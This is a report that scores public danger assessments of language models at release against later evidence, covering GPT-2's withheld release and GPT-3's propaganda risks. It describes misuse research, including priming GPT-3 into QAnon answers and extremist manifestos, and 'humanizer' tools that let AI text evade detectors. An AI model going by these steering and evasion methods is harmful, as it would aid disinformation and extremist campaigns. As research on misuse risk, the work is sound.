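# How danger assessments of language models at release have aged, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

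## What a danger assessment claims and how to score it

A danger assessment is a public judgment, made around a language model's release, of how much harm the model could do. The model's makers, their critics and the press usually make such judgments when a new model comes out. Some are warnings that a harm is likely or possible. Others are reassurances that the model is not dangerous, because it is weak, nothing new, or well defended. Both have accompanied major releases since 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and at first held back the full model. People have since used and misused many of these models, and researchers have tested them, so we can now check the early judgments against later evidence. The cases run from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026.

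Someone who calls a model dangerous may mean that it can do something harmful, that people will use it to do harm, or that its maker should not have released it. Each of these requires different evidence, so an assessment is hard to check if it is unclear which claim it makes.

### Language models and how they reach users

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, classes today's leading language models as "general-purpose AI" because one system can draft a letter, write software and answer chemistry questions. Building a leading system from scratch costs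 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most people use a model through a website such as ChatGPT. Businesses often pay for an interface (an API) that lets their own software send text to the model and receive replies. In both cases the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that the developer can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. Users can also remove the model's safeguards more easily and may use it without anyone monitoring them.

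Staged release falls between these arrangements. The developer publishes a model in steps, by size or by group of users, while watching for harm. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. It also describes a case in which the method failed. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Once weights leak, a reassurance that depends on the developer's monitoring no longer has a sound basis.

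### Who makes the assessments

The developer usually publishes the first assessment in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Much of the testing is red teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Several developers have also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Developers' documents have underemphasized malicious use. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks that developers listed in model cards, which are shorter relatives of system cards, with the harms in a public database of AI incidents. Malicious use made up over 22% of the recorded harms but 4% of the listed risks.

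A model's developer has seen the test results but also has a commercial interest in the model. Outsiders assess models too, with very different degrees of access. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its opinion. The US government finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it the next month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Academics, journalists and politicians often judge from the announcement alone.

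### Capability, misuse and policy

Capability is what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Misuse is harmful use by real people outside a test. An afternoon of testing could settle a capability claim such as "The model can write a convincing scam email." Testing can't settle the misuse claim that criminals will use the model to write scam emails, because that depends on what criminals want and what else is available to them.

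Warnings about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot easily stop, need a similar distinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task gives little evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

A policy claim, such as "The company should not have released the model", gets no score, but any forecast offered in support of it does. Later events cannot make a policy claim true or false as they can a forecast. People can call for caution or regulation without predicting harm, just as they insure houses they do not expect to burn down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those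 developers were stating their own uncertainty, which a year without an attack would not refute.

### The six parts of a claim

Scoring is only fair if the terms of the claim are fixed before anyone looks at the outcome. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the same advice to people who design safety tests. Designers should start from the decision the test will inform, such as whether to release a model. They should then pick the kind of attacker that matters for that decision, narrow this to a scenario with targets and a time frame, and work out which ability would make a critical difference to the attacker. Last, they should set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous, for example by comparing it with what attackers can already do. The paper recommends that experts agree on this level at the design stage, so that nobody argues about it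 once the results are in.

A public claim about a model can similarly be divided into six parts: the harm, who causes it, with which model, by when, on what scale, and compared with what. For example, a security consultant might say of a hypothetical model released in January 2023, "This model will let criminals write convincing scam emails within a year."

| Part | In the invented claim | What the consultant left open |
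|---|---|---|
| Harm | Convincing scam emails | Whether a well-written email is enough, or someone must lose money |
| Who does it | Criminals | Lone fraudsters or organised gangs |
| With which model | "This model" | Whether a successor or a rival's model counts |
| By when | January 2024 | Nothing |
| On what scale | Not stated | A handful of cases or a large share of all scams |
| Compared with what | Not stated, though "let" implies that criminals could not do it before | Human writers, old templates, translation software |

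The last two rows cause most of the difficulty in scoring, as one real case shows. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and manipulative messages, and they ran an automated chatbot as a flirtatious receptionist. The harm, the culprits and the model are clear, but the scale is uncertain. The scammers' own inputs suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

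The comparison is weaker still. Romance scams are much older than AI, and OpenAI thought targeted advertising had been a key driver of this one. The same report describes a Chinese user who asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation (a covert, organised attempt to sway public opinion) against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the operation went ahead without its help.

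Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had, so evidence that someone used the model is not evidence of uplift. Sources use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, while Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses it for the extra harm done with AI. Marginal risk, a term from the debate over open-weight models, is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible.

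Few people who make claims about a model's danger at release supply all six parts. When a part is missing, the scorer has to use the plainest reading. For instance, "criminals" is plural, so a single case is not enough. If no reading is plain, the claim is left unscored. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *To Err is AI*, where they judged the hackers' reports on OLMo. Nobody could show that the model had violated its intended behaviour until its makers had written down what they intended.

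### Five scores and two dates

Each claim receives one of five scores.

- Borne out: the harm or ability appeared at about the time and scale claimed.
- Borne out late: it appeared, but later than claimed, usually through stronger models.
- Not borne out so far: there is no good evidence of it yet, though it could still happen.
- Contradicted: the evidence shows the claim was wrong.
- Cannot be scored: the claim is too vague, or the evidence too thin, to judge.

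A warning counts as "contradicted" only if the available evidence would have shown the harm had it occurred. A lack of reports is not enough on its own. "Cannot be scored" is also a finding. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) set a precedent for it in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, where they decline to estimate a harm when experts cannot agree or when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

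Reassurances are scored the same way. A reassurance predicts that harm will not occur, so harm that does occur contradicts it. It is borne out only if people looked where the harm would have shown and found none. Harm done with a much stronger successor does not contradict a reassurance about the earlier model alone. A reassurance about a release can therefore be borne out on time even if a warning about the same release is borne out late.

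Many claims name no date, and an undated warning can never be proved wrong. This report therefore scores undated claims two years after the model's release and again as of December 2026. If a claim sets its own deadline, it gets its first score then. The two-year interval is a convention that gives misuse time to surface and investigators time to publish before later models have completely changed the situation. Scores are provisional for models released less than two years before December 2026. One reason to keep the two scores separate is that older warnings have had more time to come true late.

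Every case study ends with a table in the same format. For the invented consultant's row, suppose no incident came to light by January 2024, and that in 2025 police in two countries caught gangs using the model's successor to write scam emails they could not have written before.

| Claim | Who said it | Date | First score | Score today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model will let criminals write convincing scam emails within a year | Security consultant (invented) | January 2023 | Not borne out so far (January 2024) | Borne out late | Police cases of 2025, involving the successor model (invented) |

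If a sound trial had instead found that fraudsters did equally well without either model, the score would be "contradicted", no matter how many gangs had used one of them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Developers' threat reports are the best proof that misuse has happened, because investigators can see the account, the requests and sometimes the victims. But the reports contain only what a company detects and chooses to publish, so misuse of an open-weight model on a private computer may never appear in them. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 collection "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Trends are especially hard to infer from such reports. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and whose methods it knew enough about to classify. The share they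 rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Incident databases collect harms from many companies, mostly from news reports. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the two best-known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, held 1,460 and 9,218 incidents respectively. A harm enters either one only if someone notices it, recognises that AI played a part, records it and reports it, and if the report then reaches the database and falls within its scope. This process easily captures dramatic harms to English speakers but seldom captures slow or diffuse ones. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that entries can also arrive months late.

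Entry counts are also hard to interpret because a rising total can reflect a mix of more reporting, more use of AI and more harm per use. One entry can also cover many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Because some entries were composite accounts rather than single events, they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. A database can help show that a warning was borne out, but the absence of matching entries is weak evidence that the warning was wrong.

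Controlled trials come closest to measuring uplift, because they compare people who have the model with people who do not. But they are slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts the work at weeks to months, during which the AI systems change. Researchers also cannot recruit terrorists, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes, and AI company employees, who are convenient substitutes, may be more technically skilled than many real attackers. Samples are often small, so a trial that finds no difference may have missed one. The result applies to the model and people tested, and may not hold for a stronger model a year later.

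Independent tests of a model are quicker and check the developer's claims, but they measure the model's ability rather than its use, and they can misjudge that ability. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find a weakness in a piece of software. If the weakness appeared in the training data, the model may be recalling it rather than discovering it. If the model has internet access, it may look the answer up, but if the testers cut that access, they no longer imitate a real attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. Passing a test can support a claim about a model's capability, but for a claim about misuse it shows only that one obstacle is gone.

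### Warnings that defeat themselves

A warning can look false because people acted on it. Suppose the invented consultant's remark had led the developer to block requests for scam emails and mail providers to tighten their filters, and fraud had then stayed level. The remark may still have been correct and useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a technical paper on AI design, says we should want "self-negating prophecies" from a machine asked about future risks, and describes a forecaster built to answer as though nobody would ever read the forecast. Human forecasters can more simply predict what will happen "if no action is taken", as *Save 2050* (2026) recommends for a public prediction platform.

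A warning's score depends on whether it was conditional. If it predicted harm unless people acted, and they did act, it cannot be scored without evidence from somewhere the defence was missing, such as an open-weight model of similar strength. If it predicted harm unconditionally and the harm has not happened, it is scored as not borne out so far, and the defence is listed in the evidence column.

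This allowance is open to abuse, since anyone whose prediction failed can claim that precautions prevented the harm. A defence counts only if it came after the warning, was aimed at the predicted harm and left evidence that it worked, such as blocked attempts or repaired software. A reassurance can also make itself false, if people who believe a model is harmless stop guarding against it.

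## GPT-2 in 2019: fake news, spam and a withheld model

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. One sample was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that staff had picked the samples by hand. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

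OpenAI expected good uses, such as writing assistants and translation. It could also "imagine" four malicious ones:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money)

This list states the harm but few of the other five parts of a claim. OpenAI gave no date or scale and described the culprits only as malicious actors, some of them political. It wrote of "these models" in general, so harm done with a successor to GPT-2 also counts. It also hinted at a comparison, since it thought the technology was making fake content cheaper to produce.

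Because of these concerns, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. It withheld the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model but hoped to gain time for discussion.

Shevlane reports two further motives in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with people involved. One OpenAI employee thought researchers should start changing their publication habits before models became more dangerous. The same employee had noticed Google researchers describing "realistic, long articles" as a possible use of a similar system, and wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first. The decision to withhold GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI thought this particular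 model was.

### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous" came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so a wave of stories appeared on the same day. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". A day later Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed the judgment to OpenAI, although every remark he quoted from OpenAI was milder. The full headline of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* called the generator "too dangerous to release". TechCrunch's headline of 17 February, which Bailey recorded in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good*, read "it's considered too dangerous to release", without identifying who considered it so.

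By November, the stronger wording had become standard. Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) described GPT-2 as an algorithm its creators "initially deemed too dangerous to release".

OpenAI tried to correct this. According to The Next Web, it said it had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. It wasn't sure the model was safe, and it was more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. The Next Web still blamed OpenAI for sending reporters one email that mixed news of a model with an argument about publishing ethics. "Too dangerous" and "we are not sure" should be scored separately, because a harmless release would count against the first claim but would not refute the second.

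### What researchers replied

Many specialists in language processing thought GPT-2 was nothing special. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, agreed that fabricated text posed some risk to society, but in a post carried by Zeus News he called the model "science-as-usual", a step he would expect from any of tens of laboratories within a month or two. He also thought a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could spread fake news too, and asked whether people should stop making babies. In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, said that withholding the model would hurt researchers with few resources and do little to stop malicious ones.

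The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for publishing a bullet-point list of risks without evidence or a rigorous assessment, and for letting a few journalists try the full model while refusing academics. The criticism was largely fair. The only demonstration in the announcement that came close to misuse was a version of GPT-2 that wrote Amazon reviews to order.

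Hugh Zhang, an editor at an online magazine, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. He also compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which he said had done little damage because everyone knew that photographs could be faked. Part of his case relied on a link to the wrong page of unselected samples, and he wrote in a correction that the right samples were "much closer" to the hand-picked stories.

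In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019), co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, thought his colleagues had missed the point. He accepted that the method was not new, but said the results amazed every layperson he had spoken to. He was more certain of harm than OpenAI was, writing "I'm sure it will be used maliciously". He estimated that another organisation would need about $100,000 and at least a couple of months to copy the model. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it, because release would bring misuse sooner but withholding it would leave the public with fewer defences.

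Howard had also told The Verge that the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose, which would "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, used that quotation in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Fake comments to the US telecoms regulator had been easy to spot because they were nearly identical, and GPT-2 could vary the wording without extra effort. Zelikman expected someone to publish an equivalent model within a few months, but he supported withholding GPT-2 because it let the field practise on a case with modest stakes.

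The Berkman Klein Center's *Could ‘fake text’ be the next global political threat?* (2019) quotes Yochai Benkler of Harvard as saying that large volumes of false text would probably not affect most disinformation. His claim concerns influence operations, which the next section covers.

### The staged release and the copies

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted staged release, and it gave a reason for each new size. (The sizes below are OpenAI's later counts. It first gave the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

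| Date | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Much smaller than the full model, for researchers to experiment with |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August 2019 | 774 million | Many beneficial uses and no misuse found |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August model, and still no strong evidence of misuse |

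Other researchers were building their own versions. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news. The team held back the largest version but, according to Shevlane, emailed it to researchers after little more than a Google search of their names. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 with about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. He planned to publish it, and OpenAI's staff did not quite persuade him otherwise when they talked to him about disinformation. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, then persuaded him with a different argument. That researcher did not expect the release to do much direct harm, but wanted the field to learn caution before more powerful systems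 arrived. Leahy explained in *Addendum* that his model had also turned out to be weaker than he had thought.

In August, Gokaslan and Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they and their colleagues described in a post titled *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. The model performed slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, which users could steer towards a chosen style, such as that of a conspiracy forum. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

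Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed a malicious downloader by four to seven months. By that estimate, Howard and Zelikman's forecasts were about right and Lipton's forecast of a month or two was too short, though several laboratories did replicate the model within six months. Even people who sympathised with the staged release disagreed about it. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen of Nvidia doubted that staging had helped, because the model was so easy to copy, but thought it set a useful precedent.

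### OpenAI's findings in November 2019

OpenAI published the full model in November, together with the report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The report sorts potential abusers into three tiers: people with few skills or resources, people able to build a tool such as a spam program, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. The team monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly while the press was covering it, but they showed little technical understanding, and interest had declined by mid-May. The team found no malicious code being shared and only a few explicit plans for misuse.

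Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the two lower tiers posed a less immediate threat than they had thought. They could not say the same of the top tier, states, because states do not plan operations on public forums. They also noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" therefore meant little for states, though it did follow a real search for misuse by the two lower tiers.

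The evidence on capability was firmer. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. They generated 20 continuations with each of three model sizes, kept the three or four most readable, and showed these to survey participants. About 66% found the samples from the 355-million-parameter model credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. In an earlier group, whose results OpenAI reported in August, 72% found the GPT-2 text credible and 83% found the Times article credible.

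These figures describe GPT-2 with a human editor who discards most of its output. This roughly matches how a propagandist who checks each article would use the model, but not how a spammer who sends out everything would. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study in which a script filtered the output. The three models' text scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on a ten-point credibility scale. OpenAI cited the small gap between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. Many participants noticed factual errors in the text but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

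OpenAI also built a detector that distinguished GPT-2's text from human text with about 95% accuracy. The test passages were several hundred words long, and half were machine-written. Accuracy fell on shorter passages, to around 90% at 70 words.

An accuracy of 95% is poor for a filter. Suppose machines write 100 of every 10,000 posts on a forum, and the detector misclassifies 5% of both machine and human posts. It catches 95 of the 100 machine posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. It expected detection to become harder as models grew.

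### Jack Clark's review in 2024

Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work in 2019 and later joined Anthropic, returned to these forecasts after five years in *Import AI 375* (2024). He judged that all four malicious uses had come about, but "mostly" with much better systems and far later than he had expected, and that they had so far mattered less than he had feared. He was grading his own work and offered no counts, so his review is a well-informed opinion, though he did volunteer where his forecasts had been off.

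Clark said OpenAI got the timing wrong because its staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, and few organisations have such skills. In his view, misuse grew once tools such as ChatGPT made the technology simple to use. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had already called an easy public interface for generating text "a substantial threat" and said it was hard to predict when one would appear.

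Clark also admitted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its list, having tested fake news but not impersonation. He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy had similarly told Shevlane that making something off limits makes it more enticing. The Brown students' reconstruction of OpenAI's unpublished dataset remained in use after the dispute. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put its downloads at close to 500,000 a month.

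Withholding a model can delay others for as long as it is expensive to copy, but GPT-2 did not stay expensive for long. Clark cited an estimate that training it cost about $50,000 in 2019 and calculated that the same job cost about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024) noted that training the smallest version then took 90 minutes and cost $20.

### Machine-written text on the web by 2026

According to Clark, the most disruptive use of language models by 2024 was publishing low-grade text to make money, a use OpenAI had not listed. Howard's remark about filling the web with plausible prose came closer to predicting this, although he had propaganda in mind.

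Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of AI text across the whole web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages from public web archives covering January 2019 to August 2026, and corrected for the programs' known errors. The share of pages with text that AI had written or edited barely rose until early 2023. By August 2026 it was about 24%, and since early 2025 it had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year.

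Most of the growth was on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. On these sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected sites. The same study cites an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local papers.

Studies of new material find higher shares of AI text, since people wrote the older pages still online. The search-marketing firm Graphite classified 55,400 English articles and lists and found that mainly AI-written pieces reached 48% of new articles within two years of ChatGPT's launch and have stayed at about half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study that estimated that about 35% of new websites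 contained at least some AI text by mid-2025.

These studies don't separate filler from other machine-written text, so a dog-walking service that has a chatbot tidy its home page counts as much as a site with a thousand machine-written product reviews. They also don't measure how many people read the text they count. The 24% is best read as an upper limit on the share of web pages that are machine-written filler, and the true share could be far smaller. Machine-written text has not drowned out other speech on the web, especially on the sites that others link to most.

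### Whether AI text can still be detected

Detection has improved since 2019, although the models have become far better writers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested leading models and commercial detectors on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. At Gemini's rates, a detector on the imaginary forum of 10,000 posts would catch 97 machine posts and falsely flag about one human post. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), by another group, also reports only one false alarm from Pangram in 5,000 human abstracts.

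Text of mixed authorship is harder to detect. In the same test of scientific abstracts, Pangram labelled 26.5% to 45.2% of those rewritten by a model as fully human, depending on the field. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested "humanizers", tools that reword machine text to hide its origin, and found that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites after this treatment. Spammers are now easy to catch if they don't disguise their text, but can often escape by spending a little on rewording. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words at $27 with one of OpenAI's models and $376 with Pangram, which is a lot for a platform with millions of posts a day.

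### Scores

The full model came out in November 2019, so undated claims are first scored as of November 2021. Little harm followed even after August 2019, when anyone could download an equivalent model, so withholding GPT-2 does not explain why there was so little.

The headline claim that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release" is partly a policy judgment, which this report does not score, but it also implies that releasing the model would do serious harm. GPT-2 has been public for seven years. A flood of fake articles would have shown up in the web archives, which contain almost no AI text from before 2023. Some minor misuse may have gone unnoticed in email and private messages, which the archives don't cover, but it would not amount to serious harm.

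| Claim | Who said it | Date | First score | Score today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 can write text that feels close to human quality | OpenAI | February 2019 | Borne out | Borne out | Cornell surveys, with hand-picked samples |
| People could use such models for fake news, impersonation, faked posts and spam | OpenAI | February 2019 | Not borne out so far | Borne out late | Little misuse of GPT-2 found; Clark saw all four uses later, mostly with stronger models |
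| GPT-2 is too dangerous to release | Newspaper and website headlines | February 2019 | Not borne out so far | Contradicted | Seven years of public access; almost no AI text in web archives before 2023 |
| Machine text could drown out all other speech | Jeremy Howard | February 2019 | Not borne out so far | Not borne out so far | AI text on about 24% of web pages in August 2026 |
| Such text would be impossible to filter | Jeremy Howard | February 2019 | Cannot be scored (no flood to filter) | Contradicted, except for disguised text | Desai and colleagues: 97% caught, almost no false alarms |
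| None of OpenAI's samples is good enough for direct misuse | Zhang | February 2019 | Contradicted | Contradicted | Readers found hand-picked GPT-2 articles about as credible as a real one |
| Tens of laboratories could produce the same within a month or two | Zachary Lipton | February 2019 | Not borne out so far (April 2019) | Borne out late | Grover after three months; more than five replications by August |
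| Someone will publish an equivalent within a few months | Zelikman | Early 2019 | Borne out (August 2019) | Borne out | The Brown students' model |
| Misuse by less skilled people is not as immediate as feared | Solaiman and colleagues | November 2019 | Borne out | Borne out | Forum monitoring; AI text on the web barely grew until early 2023 |
| Easy interfaces could let unskilled people misuse text generators | Solaiman and colleagues | November 2019 | Not borne out so far | Borne out | Clark: misuse rose with tools such as ChatGPT |
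| Detection will get harder as models grow | OpenAI | November 2019 | Cannot be scored | Contradicted, except for disguised text | About 95% accuracy in 2019; 97% caught in 2026, with far fewer false alarms |

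## GPT-3 in 2020: automated propaganda

In May 2020, six months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Someone who wanted a particular kind of propaganda could now paste in a few paragraphs instead of collecting samples and spending hours training the model on them, as GPT-2 had required. Most outside warnings about GPT-3 therefore concerned influence operations.

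### OpenAI's own assessment

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent student essays and abuse of legal and government processes as possible misuses. Many of these schemes need people who can write well, so the team expected them to become easier with a model that writes well.

OpenAI was still monitoring online forums, and after the talk about GPT-2 died down it had seen few experiments and no successful use. It concluded that the threat from people with low or moderate skills was "not immediate", though much more reliable models could change that. OpenAI also consulted professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. The analysts had seen no change in those groups' operations since GPT-2. They thought language models might not be worth much investment, because nobody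 had shown that the models beat existing ways of producing text and methods for controlling the content were still crude.

Brown and colleagues also explained why a fluent model might save a propagandist less work than expected. A social media bot that wrote 10,000 posts a day, 99% of them sensible, would still produce 100 incoherent ones that a person had to find. The team suspected that researchers would "eventually" build models consistent and steerable enough to attract more malicious interest, but gave no date.

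The evidence on capability came from testing whether people could recognise machine-written news. The team took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website newser.com, showed models of different sizes three real articles as examples, and had each model write articles to match the headlines. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones by hand, which OpenAI had done with GPT-2's samples. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles of about 200 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written them.

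| Writer of the generated articles | Share of correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model, as a control | 86% |
| Smallest model (125 million parameters) | 76% |
| 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 52% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In a second test, with articles of about 500 words, accuracy for GPT-3 was again 52%. Only 12% of judgments about the most deceptive article, on a split in the United Methodist Church, were correct. The easiest to spot was a rambling piece about Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo.

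This was a stricter test than the earlier Cornell survey, where readers judged only whether GPT-2's text was credible. But it measured whether readers could tell if a person or a machine had written an article, and a reader can mistake a machine's article for a journalist's without believing it.

### Access through a paid interface

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it instead opened a paid interface to selected customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, smaller companies could use a model that was too expensive for them to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily by changing or withdrawing a customer's access.

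Customers had to pass a review before launching a product. OpenAI asked how risky the product was, who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It promised to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing. The arrangement also let OpenAI decide who could study the model. It admitted a few academic groups, including one at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, while tens of thousands of other applicants waited.

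### Extremist text

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), from the Middlebury group that studies terrorism and extremism, compared GPT-3 with GPT-2 in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. A year earlier, they had spent 10 to 12 hours training GPT-2 on the manifestos of white supremacist killers, after which it responded to every request in the style of a manifesto. GPT-3 could write in that style from a prompt, without additional training.

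GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers when first asked about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal. When the same questions came after three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's viewpoint, its answers consistently followed the conspiracy theory. GPT-3 also continued threads in the style of Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, and wrote manifestos for several ideologies. Given two real antisemitic posts in Russian and instructions in English, it wrote more such posts in Russian, with some grammatical errors. All the published samples came from the first or second attempt at a prompt.

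McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and were more worried about copies of GPT-3 without any. Extremists could use such a copy to fill a forum with invented members, so that visitors would think they had found a large movement. McGuffie and Newhouse thought that without safeguards, successful "weaponization" with little experimentation was "likely".

The samples support the claim that GPT-3 could imitate extremists, but there is much less evidence for the claim about radicalization. McGuffie and Newhouse listed features that help radicalize people online, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large following, and judged that GPT-3's text could supply them. They did not show the text to any readers and recommended a survey as future work. They also acknowledged that extremists' deep distrust of outsiders might make fake text less effective.

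### CSET's six tasks

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did test readers, though not extremists. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, they tried GPT-3 on six tasks that disinformation campaigns involve.

| Job | Result |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
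| Expand a headline into a story that fits a worldview | Good, and consistent after further training |
| Rewrite a news article with a different slant | Reasonably good, in a small study |
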